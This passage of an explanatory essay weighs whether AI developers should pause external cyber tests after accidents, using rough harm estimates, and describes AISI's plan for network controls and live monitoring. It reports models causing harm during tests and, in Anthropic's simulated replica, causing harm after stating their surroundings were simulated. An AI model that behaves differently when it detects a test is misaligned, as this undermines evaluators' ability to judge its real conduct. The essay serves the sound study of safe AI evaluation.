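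Suppose the developer instead delays the model's release while it repairs the test environment, and the repair cuts the chance of an accident to 1%. The pause prevents 0.45 units of harm and keeps the full benefit of testing. It is worthwhile if the delay causes less harm than it prevents. A developer that pauses tests should therefore also pause the release.

The balance also depends on how bad an accident could be. If an accident could do more than 80 units of harm, a 10% chance of one would outweigh the harm the tests are likely to prevent. The developer should then stop testing until it has made the tests safer, however useful they are. The accidents of 2026 did much less harm than that, but the same mistakes with a more capable model might exceed it.

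Stopping outside tests also leaves the developer as the main judge of its own model. Anthropic restarted its internal cyber tests before the external ones, which was reasonable for a few weeks because the known failures had occurred in outside environments. A longer halt would have removed an independent check just after the company's own checks had failed. NASA's retreat from cheap missions after 1999 shows that a few visible losses can make an organisation more cautious than the evidence warrants.

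Testers can often avoid the choice by changing the test. Many cyber tests do not need the open internet, and AISI already used detailed network controls in all its other evaluations. It plans to add them to its cyber tests, along with live monitoring, and to require a specific reason for any internet access. Simulations are safer still, but their results are harder to interpret. In Anthropic's replica, the newer models did harm only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so the test cannot show whether they would have done the same on the real internet.
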